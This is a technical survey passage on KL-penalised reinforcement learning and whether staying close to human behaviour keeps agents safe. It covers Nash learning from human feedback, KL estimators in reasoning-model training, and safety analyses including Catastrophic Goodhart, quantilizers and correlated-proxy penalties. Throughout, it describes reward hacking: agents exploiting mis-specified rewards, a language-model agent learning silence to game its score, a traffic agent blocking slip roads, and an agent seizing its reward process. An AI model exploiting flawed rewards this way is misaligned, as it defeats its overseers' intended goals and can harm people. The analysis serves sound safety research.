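No-regret learning applies again when researchers replace the reward model with a game between two policies. A reward model gives each response a single score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. A group's preferences need not follow this pattern. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) instead train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first.

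Suppose 30% of people prefer response B to A, 35% prefer A to C, and 35% prefer C to B, and everyone is otherwise indifferent and chooses at random. Then B beats A 65% of the time, A beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats B 67.5% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, so a policy that only maximised a fitted score would always choose A, even though B usually beats it. If two players each try to produce the preferred response, then in the Nash equilibrium both choose A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%.

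A KL penalty reduces the contrast. The fitted scores of the three responses would differ by less than 0.07, so at λ = 0.1 the penalised policy would at most roughly double the anchor's odds of choosing A over B.

With a penalty for both players, the first maximises and the second minimises

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − λ D(π₁‖τ) + λ D(π₂‖τ),

where P(π₁ ≻ π₂) is the probability that a person prefers the first player's response. The players' interests are opposed, so this is the kind of game the convergence theorems cover. It has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium. Apart from the penalties, this policy wins at least half the time against any other. The second player exists only during training, and the game serves to combine conflicting preferences.

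Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each update improves the policy against a mixture of the current policy and the anchor, and the latest policy converges to the equilibrium. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) describes the mixture as geometric, meaning it multiplies powers of the two policies' probabilities.

Sampling from this mixture is difficult with a large language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, proposed a method (INPO) in which the model plays against its current policy:

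π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1 − λ/c} τ(y)^{λ/c} exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/c),

where c limits the size of each step. They present it as a form of Hedge. It is also exactly magnetic mirror descent, described earlier, with a step size of 1/(c − λ). If c grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/(λ²T), apart from constants. The proof assumes exact win probabilities and a limit on how far the probability of any response can move from the anchor.

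Nobody can calculate a win probability for every possible response, so INPO learns from pairs. It samples two responses from the current policy and uses a preference model to pick the better one. Training then adjusts the next policy so that the logarithm of its odds between the winner and the loser, after subtracting the contributions of π_t and τ, is close to 1/(2c). With enough pairs, minimising the squared error gives the same policy as the formula.

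The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and ran for only three rounds. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst, whereas the proof requires two drawn at random. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares responses with its own, the win rate rose from 16.0% to 42.6%. Repeated rounds of DPO with the same preference model reached 28.5%.

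The KL penalty explains little of this gain. With the penalty, INPO scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval and 37.8% on another test, Arena-Hard; without it, the scores were 41.6% and 36.5%. The tests contain 805 and 500 questions, so either difference could be due to chance, although scores were slightly higher with the penalty in every comparison. The version without the penalty still limited the size of each step.

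Relying heavily on the current policy can also slow learning, because training never compares responses that the policy never produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the regret of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially with 1/λ. The paper adds deliberate exploration, and one version of its method achieves regret of order log T.

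Some self-play methods train language models without preference data. The model learns to distinguish demonstrations from responses generated by its previous version, and a KL penalty limits each step away from that version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to imitation learning as a two-player game: one player chooses a reward that separates the model from the demonstrations, and the other chooses a policy that removes the difference. In these methods, the reward, not the KL penalty, moves the model towards the demonstrations.

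### Reasoning and agent training in 2025–26

Much reinforcement learning now uses rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Reinforcement learning also makes up a much larger share of training than it used to. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that it used about 5% as much processor time as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but more than 1.7 times as much for Beam, released in October 2026. Both changes weaken the case for a fixed anchor, because there is no learned reward model to exploit and a long training run is meant to take the model far from where it started.

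*DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe for training reasoning models, drops the penalty for the second of these reasons. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report evidence for and against a KL penalty in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. In the versions that trained stably, lighter penalties led to higher scores. But large training runs often generate responses with an older copy of the model while the current one is still updating. When the older copy was 5 to 20 updates behind, training without a penalty became unstable, and a weight of 0.005 could stabilise it.

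They also found that programs often don't apply the penalty their formulas describe. Calculating the exact divergence over whole responses takes too much computation, so programs estimate it from sampled tokens. The simplest estimate, K1, is log(π/τ) for the sampled token. Another, K3, adds τ/π − 1, which is zero on average but makes the estimate less noisy. Developers can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the training loss, with very different results.

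| Estimate | Where it enters | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Penalises D(π‖τ), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Penalises D(τ‖π) at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss only adds noise, because its derivative is that of log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. With K3 in the loss, the derivative of τ/π brings in the anchor's probabilities, which produces the reversed penalty used in HR-PPO for driving. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, uses K3 in the loss as standard. K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. With a weight of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject.

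Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, keep the penalty but let the anchor move. Their anchor is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights:

new anchor = 0.99 × old anchor + 0.01 × current model,

updated every ten training steps. They also calculate the divergence exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimate the rest by sampling. On six mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 52.8%, compared with 50.3% for GRPO.

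Their second test trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2% over seven question sets. The moving anchor raised this to 34.8%, and the more exact calculation raised it to 42.3% with D(τ‖π) but only 36.4% with D(π‖τ). Most of the improvement therefore came from how they measured the divergence. Adding a term that encouraged less predictable choices raised the result for D(π‖τ) to 42.5%.

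Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah and colleagues about whether to penalise the whole response, which counts future departures from the anchor, or each token, which counts only the current departure. Zhang and Ba argue that the token-level penalty suits long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards. In their search test, an earlier method with a moving anchor and a whole-response penalty scored only 10.6%. Shah and colleagues treated the whole-response divergence as the correct target, but their main experiments used responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so length may explain part of the disagreement.

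Other recent training methods also update the anchor during training. One of them, from *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards shorter reasoning. An anchor that moves eventually stops keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

Removing the penalty completely can be risky. Zhang and Ba found that training collapsed without a small penalty when they updated all the model's weights, and they note that large training runs commonly keep one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards based on the model's own certainty, which a model can raise without improving its answers. A penalty weight of 0.005 moderately reduced the resulting collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

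*ARMOR* (2026) argues that the usual penalty cannot make long training both stable and productive. Its experiments resumed training from a model's best version, with that version as the anchor and a range of penalty weights. Performance still declined with weights up to 0.1, while a weight of 1 discouraged both useful and harmful changes. The paper attributes this to the direction of the divergence, because D(π‖τ) only slightly penalises the model for abandoning valid lines of reasoning. *ARMOR* instead adds samples from the anchor to the training data, so that the model continues to train on those lines of reasoning.

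## What closeness to human behaviour does and does not guarantee

A penalty for departing from human behaviour can look like a safety measure. The argument has four steps:

1. People rarely do catastrophic things.
2. A model trained to imitate people therefore gives such actions very low probabilities.
3. A policy with a small KL divergence from that model keeps those actions rare.
4. An agent with the penalty will therefore rarely do anything catastrophic, even if its reward is wrong.

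*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea of keeping an agent close to human behaviour appealing but argues that it becomes unreliable for advanced agents.

### Human behaviour as a standard

People lie, take risks and make mistakes, and an accurate model of them reproduces this behaviour. Cicero's language model learned from players who deceived one another, and chess models learn the blunders people make when short of time. Cohen and colleagues' argument requires only that the demonstrators would avoid the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent, such as an agent taking control of the process that sets its reward, and not that they behave well in general.

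A rate of disasters that is acceptable for one person may be too high for software that makes many more decisions. If people take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, a perfect imitator that makes a million decisions a day will take it about once a day.

### How little divergence a rare event needs

Suppose that the anchor is a perfect model of people and gives a disastrous event a probability of ε. An agent that raises this probability to p has a divergence from the anchor of at least

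p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

The divergence equals this minimum when the agent behaves like the anchor in every other respect. If ε is one in a million, raising the probability from ε to one half takes about 6.2 nats. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that averages 0.0062 nats per step, which would look like very close imitation.

The table shows how probable the event can become under various limits on the total divergence.

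| Limit (nats) | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 6.2 | 50% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Cohen and colleagues write that with a KL constraint, bad outcomes that are unlikely under the anchor "remain very unlikely". This is true of outcomes to which the anchor gives zero probability. For outcomes that are merely rare, it holds only if the limit on KL divergence is very small.

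If KL divergence is penalised rather than capped, how often the policy causes the event depends on the reward. Making the event certain requires a divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats, so at λ = 0.1 an extra reward of about 1.4 offsets the penalty. When the two are exactly equal, the optimal policy causes the event half the time, because a mixed policy incurs a smaller penalty. With an extra reward of 1.84, it causes the event 99% of the time. At λ = 0.01, rewards a tenth as large have the same effect.

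In Diplomacy, scores run from 0 to 1, so one action cannot be worth 1.4 more than another. At λ = 0.1, a one-in-a-million action can reach a probability of at most 2.2%. But Cicero used λ = 0.003 for its own moves, where a score advantage of about 0.04 would be enough to offset the action's low probability. Cicero's short list of candidate actions probably gives more protection than the penalty, since it would rarely include such an action.

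These are worst cases. The agent has a reason to cause the event only if it is rewarded for doing so, and a correct reward function would not reward a catastrophe. The penalty therefore matters for safety mainly when the reward function is wrong.

### Imitation in unfamiliar situations

A real anchor τ only approximates h, the policy people actually follow. Behaviour cloning trains τ to make D(h‖τ) small, and the penalty keeps D(π‖τ) small. The safety argument requires D(π‖h) to be small, which does not follow from the other two. If people never take some action but the anchor gives it a probability of 1%, D(h‖τ) can still be as low as about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies this anchor exactly has D(π‖τ) = 0, but its D(π‖h) is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

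Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must give some probability to actions people would never take, because its data cannot rule them out in new situations. They prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, with more weight on shorter ones.

For each of these programs there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some simple event happens for the first time, and then pursues the agent's reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward, at a total divergence of at most Δ log 2, or about 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 100, that is 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per step over a million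 steps. (The published bound divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it looser but still valid.)

More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extremely slowly as data is added.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using the language model Mixtral as the anchor. In each conversation, the agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the total divergence over each 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

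With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 judged the original model better 89% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 85% of the time against the 10-nat agent.

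In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the share of silent turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at total divergence rather than divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitation model to a simple pattern of behaviour unlike a human's with only a small KL penalty. It does not show that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which is far less harmful than a catastrophe, and the Bayesian imitator is an idealisation that no real system implements.

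Neural anchors can also fail in the opposite way, by being too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied robot control with continuous actions, where the anchor is a normal distribution. They found that its standard deviation fell towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, where the anchor should have been least certain.

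If the agent's policy is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the means differ by 0.2, the divergence is 2 nats. It rises to about 247 nats if σ₀ falls to 0.01. The penalty then pulls the agent strongly towards the anchor's prediction in the states where that prediction is least reliable, and training becomes unstable. A heavier penalty would increase both the pull and the instability.

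Setting a minimum for σ₀ keeps the divergence from becoming enormous, but the anchor still does not become less certain away from its data. For the anchor, Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations. Agents trained with it learned much better than those using earlier methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks. But standard Gaussian processes need a lot of computation on large datasets, so this solution is hard to use for anchors trained on millions of games.

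### When errors in the reward are extreme

Suppose an agent maximises a score U = V + X, where V is the true value of an outcome and X is an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if X has a heavy tail under the anchor. A heavy tail means that P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that exp(sx) P(X > x) goes to infinity for every s > 0.

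When the score U is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Kwa and colleagues choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, while the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the anchor's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so their average is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a policy raises this probability to 1/t.

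| Threshold t | Probability under anchor | New probability | Divergence (nats) | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.08 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.50 |

The gain in average score can also be much larger. A policy that scores above one million on one response in 1,000 can raise the average by about 1,500, with a KL divergence from the anchor of only 0.03 nats. If those high scores are scoring errors, the true value hardly changes, because the other 999 responses are like the anchor's.

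A larger λ does not solve this problem. The formula for the best penalised policy divides by Z, the anchor's average of exp(U/λ). If U has a heavy tail under the anchor, Z is infinite for every λ, so there is no best policy and the penalised objective has no upper limit.

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in score from the best penalised policy is real. Independence is essential, though. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The errors average zero whatever the value of V. Yet as we select higher and higher scores, the average true value approaches 1 and stops growing, because nearly all the highest scores contain a large error. (Kwa and colleagues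 give the limit as 0, but the same calculation gives 1.)

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score. A broader search might find worse cases, and these models date from 2024 or before.

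Limiting the range of the reward, as Diplomacy's scoring does, rules out heavy tails, but it can distort rewards that have extreme values. A trading agent with a capped reward, for instance, receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. Even a bounded reward can favour rare harmful actions, as the earlier calculation showed.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from tests in simple grid worlds that such failures are a structural result of optimising an imperfect reward with a capable model. It suggests that better exploration and credit assignment may not be enough to fix them.

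### Limiting the largest increase

The KL divergence limits an average, so one action can become far more probable while the average stays small. An alternative is to limit how much any action's probability can rise.

Raising λ does this to some extent. As in Hanabi, the largest possible increase is a factor of exp(M/λ), where M is the range of the rewards. With M = 1, this factor is about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 but only 10 at λ = 0.43. The heavier penalty reduces the reward earned, though, and it limits each decision separately, so a disaster that requires six unusual choices in a row could still become up to a million times as likely at λ = 0.43.

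Quantilizers limit the increase directly. Jessica Taylor proposed them because a utility function may leave out things its operators care about, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015). For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer ranks the anchor's actions by expected reward, keeps the top actions that make up a fraction q of the anchor's probability, and samples from them.

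No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.01, an action with a one-in-a-million probability rises to at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the anchor is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of that size would allow the same action to reach a probability of 38%.

The guarantee is relative to the anchor, so average harm can be up to 1/q times the anchor's. This factor compounds over separate decisions unless the quantilizer chooses a whole plan at once. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a language model and keeps the highest-scoring one, has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

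Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖τ) = Σ (π(a) − τ(a))²/τ(a).

The chi-squared divergence squares the difference in probability and divides by the anchor's probability, so it heavily penalises large increases in the probability of rare actions. Raising a one-in-a-million event to one half gives a divergence of about 250,000, and a limit of 1 would keep the event's probability to about 0.1%. Huang and colleagues use a penalty of λ times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. With this penalty, the largest possible increase in an action's probability grows roughly in proportion to M/λ, instead of exponentially.

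The next table applies these methods to the earlier three-action example, where the expected rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The last column gives the highest probability a one-in-a-million action could reach in any single decision with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Method | Policy | Expected reward | Limit for a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0001% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.003, 0.16, 0.83 | 0.92 | 2.2% |
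| KL penalty, λ = 0.43 | 0.41, 0.53, 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.001% |
| KL and chi-squared, λ = 0.1 | 0.15, 0.78, 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.0009% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.001% |

The last three methods give almost the same protection against rare actions, but the heavy KL penalty earns the least reward. The quantilizer earns the most because it maximises expected reward subject to a limit on how much any action's probability can increase. All three give up much of the reward available from the third action because they cannot distinguish a rare excellent action from a rare disastrous one.

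Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit when the data leave out rare actions. In a version of their example, people choose a safe action 50% of the time, and it is worth 0.5. They choose each of two rare actions 5% of the time; one is worth 1 and the other 0. They choose a fourth action, also worth 0, the remaining 40% of the time. In the learned reward, the values of the two rare actions are swapped.

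With a KL penalty at λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the worthless rare action 94% of the time and earns 0.03 on average, compared with the anchor's 0.30. With the combined penalty, it chooses that action 26% of the time and earns 0.36. Raising the KL penalty to λ = 0.5 recovers most of the lost reward, bringing the average to 0.33. But as the dataset grows and the two actions become correspondingly rarer, the loss relative to the safe action shrinks exponentially more slowly with the best KL weight than with the best combined penalty.

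More recent tests used Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence at order 1. The divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability increases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained language models with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with rewards that the models could exploit by producing certain token sequences. In both tests, higher-order penalties limited extreme scores better than KL did, and the learned scores agreed better with those of a more reliable reward model.

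### Penalising the states an agent reaches

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in where it finishes. Suppose the anchor moves up or down one unit per step with equal probability, and the agent moves up 55% of the time. The divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the agent is on average 100 units above its starting point, and the anchor would finish that high less than once in 1,000 attempts. The total divergence of 5 nats reflects this change better than the per-step average does.

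Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more realistic example, in which a simulated controller gives insulin to diabetes patients but its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the anchor appears similar to it when compared action by action, yet leaves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

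They propose penalising differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of r with the true reward under the anchor. If we measure each gain over the anchor in standard deviations, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in training reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions of visited states and actions. With r = 0.8 and a gain of 1 in the training reward, the true reward rises by at least 0.19 if χ² = 2. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so an improvement is no longer certain. The bound also requires the agent to avoid anything that the anchor never does.

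The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Anchor | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
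| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

A KL penalty on actions prevented the worst failures in every environment. In traffic, the agent without a penalty learned to block motorway slip roads, which raised the average speed but left some cars waiting indefinitely. But this penalty did not clearly improve on the anchor in pandemic policy or glucose control. Most of the gain in glucose control came from applying the penalty to visited states instead of actions, while in the grid world, switching from KL to chi-squared divergence mattered more.

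The researchers chose each weight using the true reward, which developers would not have in practice. The method also needs a second neural network, trained alongside the policy, to estimate the divergence. For a language model that gives a single response, penalising states makes no difference, because the response is the only action.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compares the method of Laidlaw and colleagues with one that optimises performance under the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. The new method's objective is similar but has a tighter penalty. It achieved higher worst-case rewards in every environment tested, which is unsurprising because it optimises for them. Its results also varied less when the correlation changed. It still relies on a reasonable estimate of the correlation.

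### More cautious anchors and rewards

None of these penalties corrects an anchor that gives too much probability to actions unlike a human's. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

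If the true human policy is among the plausible models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. A policy's divergence from human behaviour is therefore no larger than its divergence from the imitator. The agent cannot take actions that people never take, because their probability is zero, but it could still often take actions that people rarely take.

The agent needs human supervision, although its requests for help become rare over time. Staying close to human behaviour may also prevent it from finding the best strategies. Nobody can yet compute the imitator for realistic problems, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to rely on an ensemble where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

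Another approach is to train the reward model to score unfamiliar responses conservatively. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested this and found that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but that training with a pessimistic one worked better without the penalty. This fits the penalty's main role in RLHF of limiting exploitation of the reward model.

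### What the penalty does secure

The penalty does limit an agent's overall departure from the anchor, since a piKL player's average divergence stays within about M/λ nats in the long run. It also makes the agent's choices easier to interpret. Rearranging the formula for the odds between two actions gives the reward advantage of action a over action b:

Q(a) − Q(b) = λ [log(π(a)/τ(a)) − log(π(b)/τ(b))].

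This lets developers work out how much extra reward the agent expects from an unusual choice. At λ = 0.1, if the agent's odds of choosing one action over another are 22,000 times the anchor's, it must estimate that the first action's value is about 1 higher. A reviewer can then check whether that estimate is credible. The calculation is less exact for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which only approximates this policy. The divergence at each step can still show where behaviour changed, as it did when the Mixtral agent began to stay silent.

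This calculation requires a fixed anchor. In theory, resetting the anchor to the current policy k times has the same effect as dividing λ by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that resetting the anchor and lowering λ reached similar scores from the learned reward model, but resetting the anchor gave a significantly higher true reward. Two training runs with the same effective penalty weight can therefore differ in true reward.
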